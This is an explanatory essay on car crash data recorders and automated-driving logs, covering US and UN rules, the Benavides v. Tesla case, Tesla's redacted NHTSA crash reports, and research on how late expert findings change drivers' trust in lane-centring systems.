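American law does not require manufacturers to install recorders, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one that met the agency's standard. The 2024 rule greatly increases how much data from before a crash these recorders must store.

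| | Earlier rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Readings per second | 2 | 10 |
| Total readings of each item | 11 | 201 |
| Distance travelled between readings at 100 km/h | 14 m | 2.8 m |

Every recorder must store the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brake was on. Recording steering is optional, but manufacturers that record it must meet the same standard.

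Manufacturers objected that the longer recordings needed more memory and backup power, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the requirement for them from September 2027 to September 2028. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply in the first year, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

In a study for NHTSA, researchers at Virginia Tech found that five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road. Twenty seconds should be enough for most lane drifts, since 90 per cent of those they studied in everyday driving lasted no more than six seconds from leaving the lane to recovery.

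Even a long recording may not show whether a driver's hand movement or a system failure came first. US rules do not require recorders to store whether any automation was on. Some 2021 cars stored the status of adaptive cruise control or lane departure warning anyway, but NHTSA's list of examples does not include lane centring. The timing is also imprecise, since a reading labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. If the steering assistance stopped half a second before the hand moved, the recorder could show the two events in the wrong order.

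NHTSA agreed that driver-assistance data might help investigators, but considered it outside the scope of a rule about recording time. The car industry's trade association had warned that some manufacturers might stop recording such optional data to make room for the longer recordings.

Europe has a different rule, UN Regulation 160, which has required recorders in new types of cars and vans since 6 July 2022 and in all new ones since 7 July 2024. It requires 23 items of pre-crash data, and a version that took effect in July 2024 added data on modern safety technologies. But the rule requires only five seconds of data, at two readings per second. A European investigator may therefore learn more about the state of the car's systems, but over a shorter period.

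### Records of who was driving

Some automated cars have a second device, called a data storage system for automated driving. It stores time-stamped entries showing whether the human or the machine was in control, rather than a continuous record of speed and braking. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and came into force in January 2021, requires this device. It must log each time the lane-keeping system switches on, each takeover request, and the reason for each switch-off, such as the driver overriding the system by steering.

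Such a log could settle the question about the drift, and it doesn't depend on a crash. But it is required only for Level 3 systems. The driver in the example has a Level 2 system and is more likely to be left without an answer. In the United States, an engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt a technical standard for these devices. NHTSA declined because its rule concerned crash recorders, but it is taking part in UN talks on automated driving that may lead to a requirement.

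Manufacturers also keep their own logs, which can contain much more. After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer packages the relevant data into what the company calls a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla wirelessly, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (April 2025).

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others can usually retrieve them only with consent, under a court order or for safety research. The Act does not give owners the same clear claim to a log on a manufacturer's server, so an owner may control the record of speed and braking but not the log that identifies the cause.

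### From the wreck to a published finding

Someone has to keep the car until its data has been copied for analysis, but an insurer may write it off and send it for scrap before then. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurers to hold the car until they know what happened.

An investigator then connects a download tool, which American rules require manufacturers to make commercially available, and copies the data without changing them. The investigator next matches the recording with other evidence, such as tyre marks and video. Cui (2026), in *Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction*, combined recorder, GPS and video data from real crashes. The reconstructed speeds were accurate to within 1 km/h and the final parking position to within 0.3 metres. Such a reconstruction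 shows how a car moved, but not why its automation behaved as it did. To find that out, investigators need the system's logs and often the manufacturer's help in reading them.

The analysis ends with a judgement about cause, which is then reviewed and published. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and determines their probable cause. The table compares three of its investigations with a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida.

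| Crash | Date of crash | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in Williston, Florida | May 2016 | NTSB, September 2017 | 16 months |
| Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona | March 2018 | NTSB, November 2019 | 20 months |
| Tesla in Mountain View, California | March 2018 | NTSB, February 2020 | 23 months |
| Tesla in Key Largo, Florida | April 2019 | Jury, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |

The NTSB published preliminary reports on the Tempe and Mountain View crashes within three months. These gave facts about the final seconds but no probable cause. A driver could learn from a preliminary report whether the system was on, but would have to wait to learn who was at fault.

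The drivers in the Williston and Mountain View crashes died, and the person at the wheel in Tempe was an employee testing the car, so none of the three NTSB investigations could correct the trust of an ordinary owner who had survived the crash. The NTSB addresses its recommendations to manufacturers and public bodies, so other owners may hear about a finding only from the news.

A recall can reach far more people. NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars and updated their software. Manufacturers have to notify owners of a recall, so even owners who had never had a failure could learn about the defect. But a recall notice describes a general problem, so a driver can't learn from it whether their own hand caused the car to drift on a particular evening.

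### What the data showed in Benavides v. Tesla

The Key Largo case shows how much recorded data can add to a driver's account. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

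The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit that Autopilot imposed on such roads. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert without giving a reason.

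About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had also displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. A standard event data recorder would not have recorded this alert, even under the 20-second rule.

McGee blamed himself at first. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking, and told the police that he had run the stop sign. He later testified that he believed Autopilot, the automatic emergency braking and the collision warning had all malfunctioned, because the car had not prevented the crash.

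The order of events doesn't support the idea that recorded data changed McGee's mind. His reported reason for the later belief was the crash itself and what he had expected of the car, including that it would stop for a parked vehicle. By then he also had an interest in sharing the blame, since the victims' side had a claim against him, which he settled separately. The two accounts are compatible, because a driver can fail to watch the road while a system fails to warn him.

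In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carried on using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Prompt feedback about his own behaviour had not stopped him from relying too much on the system, so a late report might not have either.

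The data left room for the two sides to dispute whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The victims' own expert, Alan Moore, never concluded that the emergency braking should have come on. An expert analysis can therefore establish what happened second by second without showing whether the system failed or worked as designed.

### Three minutes or six years?

Electrek (2025), a news site strongly critical of Tesla's conduct, reports from the trial transcript that the car sent its data snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later maintained that it couldn't find the data.

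The victims' lawyers eventually turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), the lawyers watched him find the key data within minutes in a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot unit. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Electrek accuses Tesla of deceiving the police and the victims' side. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told a reporter that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, according to The Spokesman-Review. He told the jury that Tesla would never think of hiding the data.

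In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable, and the company was ordered to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

Technical analysis accounted for little of the six-year delay, whoever was right about the missing snapshot. A car that can send its data in three minutes could in principle send its owner a short summary the same evening. That summary would be much less reliable than a full investigation, but it could show whether Autopilot had been on and when it switched off. The usual gap in timing between an alarm and an expert report is therefore due as much to how companies and courts handle data as to the limits of the technology.

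The verdict is also hard for other drivers to use. The 33 per cent figure is a jury's division of responsibility for one crash. It doesn't mean that the system fails in a third of dangerous situations or that it contributed a third of the physical cause. A Tesla owner deciding when to use Autopilot would learn more from knowing that the car detected the parked vehicle and didn't brake.

### Crash reports with the cause blacked out

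In most crashes, no lawyer or hacker recovers the data. Since 2021, NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving driver assistance under its Standing General Order. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash met certain conditions, such as an injury or a towed vehicle.

According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of these reports. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which is also Level 2 and requires supervision. In nearly all its reports, Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. By Electrek's count, the description is blacked out in all but 2 of 3,953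 reports. One of the two has no description, and the other explains that the crash was included by mistake. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

Tesla argues that publication would harm it commercially. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about data on eight incidents, the company said the material would reveal how its software works, what data its cars collect and how it investigates incidents. These are plausible trade secrets, but they don't obviously justify hiding a plain description of every crash. Tesla itself released descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in May 2026, Electrek reports.

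Electrek's journalists matched the remaining details, such as the time, town and model, with news stories about fatal crashes. By October they had identified nine crashes in which a driver-assistance system had been on, a fact the original stories had not mentioned. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that they had found three more by November.

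Knowing that a system was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash. In one case, a Tesla stood still in a live lane of a Florida motorway until a lorry hit it, and the police couldn't explain why it had stopped. The driver-assistance system may have braked for something that wasn't there, or it may have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. The first explanation should lower other owners' trust in the system, and the second might raise it. The blacked-out description of the crash might show them which is right.

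Withholding the cause can therefore lead owners to trust the system too little or too much. Some may assume the system was to blame in all twelve crashes, while others never learn that it was on. Without the software version, owners also can't tell whether a failure involved the software in their own car.

Companies' published summaries can also mislead. A letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) criticizes the safety statistics for FSD. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The difference could matter a good deal, because 12 of the 55 crashes after accidental overrides that NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation came five seconds or more after the steering switched off. The letter also notes that Tesla receives no data automatically when a crash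 destroys the car's communication equipment, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing.

European drivers face similar secrecy. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

Open records can give people good reason to trust a system more. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read published descriptions of crashes involving Level 4 cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The finding doesn't apply to Level 2 systems, but it shows that researchers can use published descriptions to compare an automated system's safety with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn, however,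 that reading each description by hand won't be practical as the number of crashes grows.

### When the recorder contradicts the driver

In 2010, NHTSA began collecting data from recorders in Toyota cars after drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota had already recalled some models because the accelerator could stick or become trapped. Many people suspected a fault in the electronic throttle, which the pedal controls with a signal instead of a cable.

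The inquiry, which reported in early 2011, is a rare case in which investigators could compare many drivers' accounts with recorded data. Drivers often said they had been pressing the brake. In most of the crashes NHTSA examined, the recorder showed no braking or only late braking, which suggested that the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. NASA engineers looked for an electronic fault that could have caused the sudden acceleration and didn't find one.

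These drivers may have believed what they said. Someone who aims for the brake and hits the accelerator feels a pedal go down and the car speed up, just as they would if the brakes had failed and the throttle had opened by itself. Only recorded pedal data could distinguish the two cases.

The recorders were also limited because the rule allows manufacturers to record either the accelerator pedal or the engine throttle, and NHTSA accepts that the two don't always match in cars with electronic controls. A recording of an open throttle can't show whether a foot or a faulty computer opened it. The brake reading is better evidence against a driver's account, but a sceptical driver could still object that it came from the same car's electronics.

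The inquiry didn't measure whether the drivers accepted its findings or trusted their cars again. It also concerned an ordinary control system, not automated driving. For lane centring, it mainly shows that drivers can be sincere and certain about which of their own actions came before a failure, yet still be wrong.

### Would a driver accept the finding?

Measuring how expert findings affect trust requires trust ratings from just before and just after publication, which the best-known surveys don't provide. The American Automobile Association found that 63 per cent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle in late 2017, and 73 per cent in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. The rise may reflect news of the crash, but not the NTSB's finding, which came more than a year later. The survey also covered the general public, most of whom had never used such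 a vehicle.

An experiment on corrections gives a reason to doubt that a later analysis changes trust. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert asked people to read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. People first read that a short circuit near a cupboard containing oil paint and gas cylinders had started the fire, and later read a correction saying that the cupboard had been empty. When asked about the fire afterward, many still used the paint and gas to explain it, even though they remembered the correction.

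Johnson and Seifert also found that the correction had about the same effect whether it came directly after the false message or several messages later. Giving people another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson, helped more. People seem reluctant to give up an explanation if doing so leaves them without one.

If drivers react like the people in the experiment, a report that only clears them of blame may not change much. Telling a driver that their hand did not switch off the steering rules out one explanation without giving another. Experts can often supply the true cause, such as the camera losing the worn lane markings, which gives the driver a new explanation to replace the old one. But the people in the experiment were reading about a stranger's fire, and the longest delay was a matter of minutes. A driver who has believed for two years that their hand slipped may be harder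 to convince.

A small change in trust after a late report isn't always a sign of stubbornness. The ideal reasoner described earlier had 19 clean drives and one drift. If it learned right after the drift that the system had failed, its estimate of the system's reliability would fall from 0.952 to 0.909. If it learned this 20 months later, after 40 clean drives each month, its estimate would fall only from 820/821 to 820/822, about 0.1 of a percentage point.

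The finding matters much more if it identifies the conditions in which the system fails. Suppose the report attributes the failure to worn markings, and only ten of those clean drives were on roads with worn markings. The estimate for those roads falls from 11/12 (0.917) to 11/13 (0.846). An experimenter who asked only about overall trust would see almost no effect, even though the driver had good reason to steer by hand on roads with worn markings.

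Hindsight bias makes late findings harder to learn from. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought it was too small to justify the cost. When others judged the same decision after a flood, a majority thought the city had been negligent not to take the precautions.

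In hindsight, the failure on the bend will look obvious to someone reading the crash report, who may conclude that only a careless driver or engineer would have trusted the system there. That reader would then see no reason to change their own behaviour. Hindsight can also distort research, because drivers who have read the report may remember trusting the system less than they did. Experimenters therefore need to record trust before drivers learn the finding, rather than ask them to recall it afterwards.

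The source of a finding also matters. Suppose a driver thinks a system failure and their own hand are equally likely to have caused the drift. Independent investigators identify the right cause 90 per cent of the time. The manufacturer blames the driver in 95 per cent of cases where the driver was at fault, but also in 70 per cent of cases where the system was. The table shows how likely the driver should consider a system failure after each finding.

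| Finding | From independent investigators | From the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The driver caused it | 10% | 42% |
| The system failed | 90% | 86% |

The manufacturer's report blaming the driver should barely change the driver's mind, even if it is true. An admission of fault from the same company is almost as convincing as an independent finding. These percentages are invented, but they show why a driver may reasonably give little weight to an accurate report from a company with an interest in the answer. Campaigning journalists and people who work for victims have interests too.

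A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could give drivers an ambiguous drift in a simulator, then ask them what caused it and how much they trust the system. Some drivers would receive a finding about the cause the same day and others two months later, in the same words and from the same source. In each group, the system would cause half of the drifts and the driver the other half. Afterwards, the drivers would choose which roads to use lane centring on, as in the test suggested earlier for alarms.

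### Is a late analysis worth having?

The best argument for expert analysis is that it is the only way to tell some causes apart, such as a lost lane marking and an accidental override. Investigators can also compare many crashes. NHTSA's staff examined hundreds of reports and found that dozens of drivers had switched off Autosteer without meaning to, a pattern no single driver could have discovered.

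Findings from an investigation may reach other drivers before they experience the same failure. An owner might learn from a recall notice that lane centring fails on worn markings before ever experiencing it. That owner is forewarned, like the drivers in *The more you know* whose trust showed no significant drop after a malfunction. Investigations may therefore do more to calibrate future users' trust than to correct the trust of the driver who had the failure.

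However, the finding comes too late to inform hundreds of decisions by the driver who had the failure. Investigators also examine an unusual selection of failures, because recorders save data from crashes but not from the many drifts that drivers correct in time. What the public sees depends on which records companies release.

Late findings can also go out of date. The jury in the Key Largo case reached its verdict in 2025 on a car that crashed in 2019, and Tesla had changed its software many times in between. An owner who accepted the evidence and judged a 2025 car by it might trust the car too little if engineers had fixed the fault, or too much if an update had introduced a new one. The owner would need to know whether the finding still applied to the software in their car.
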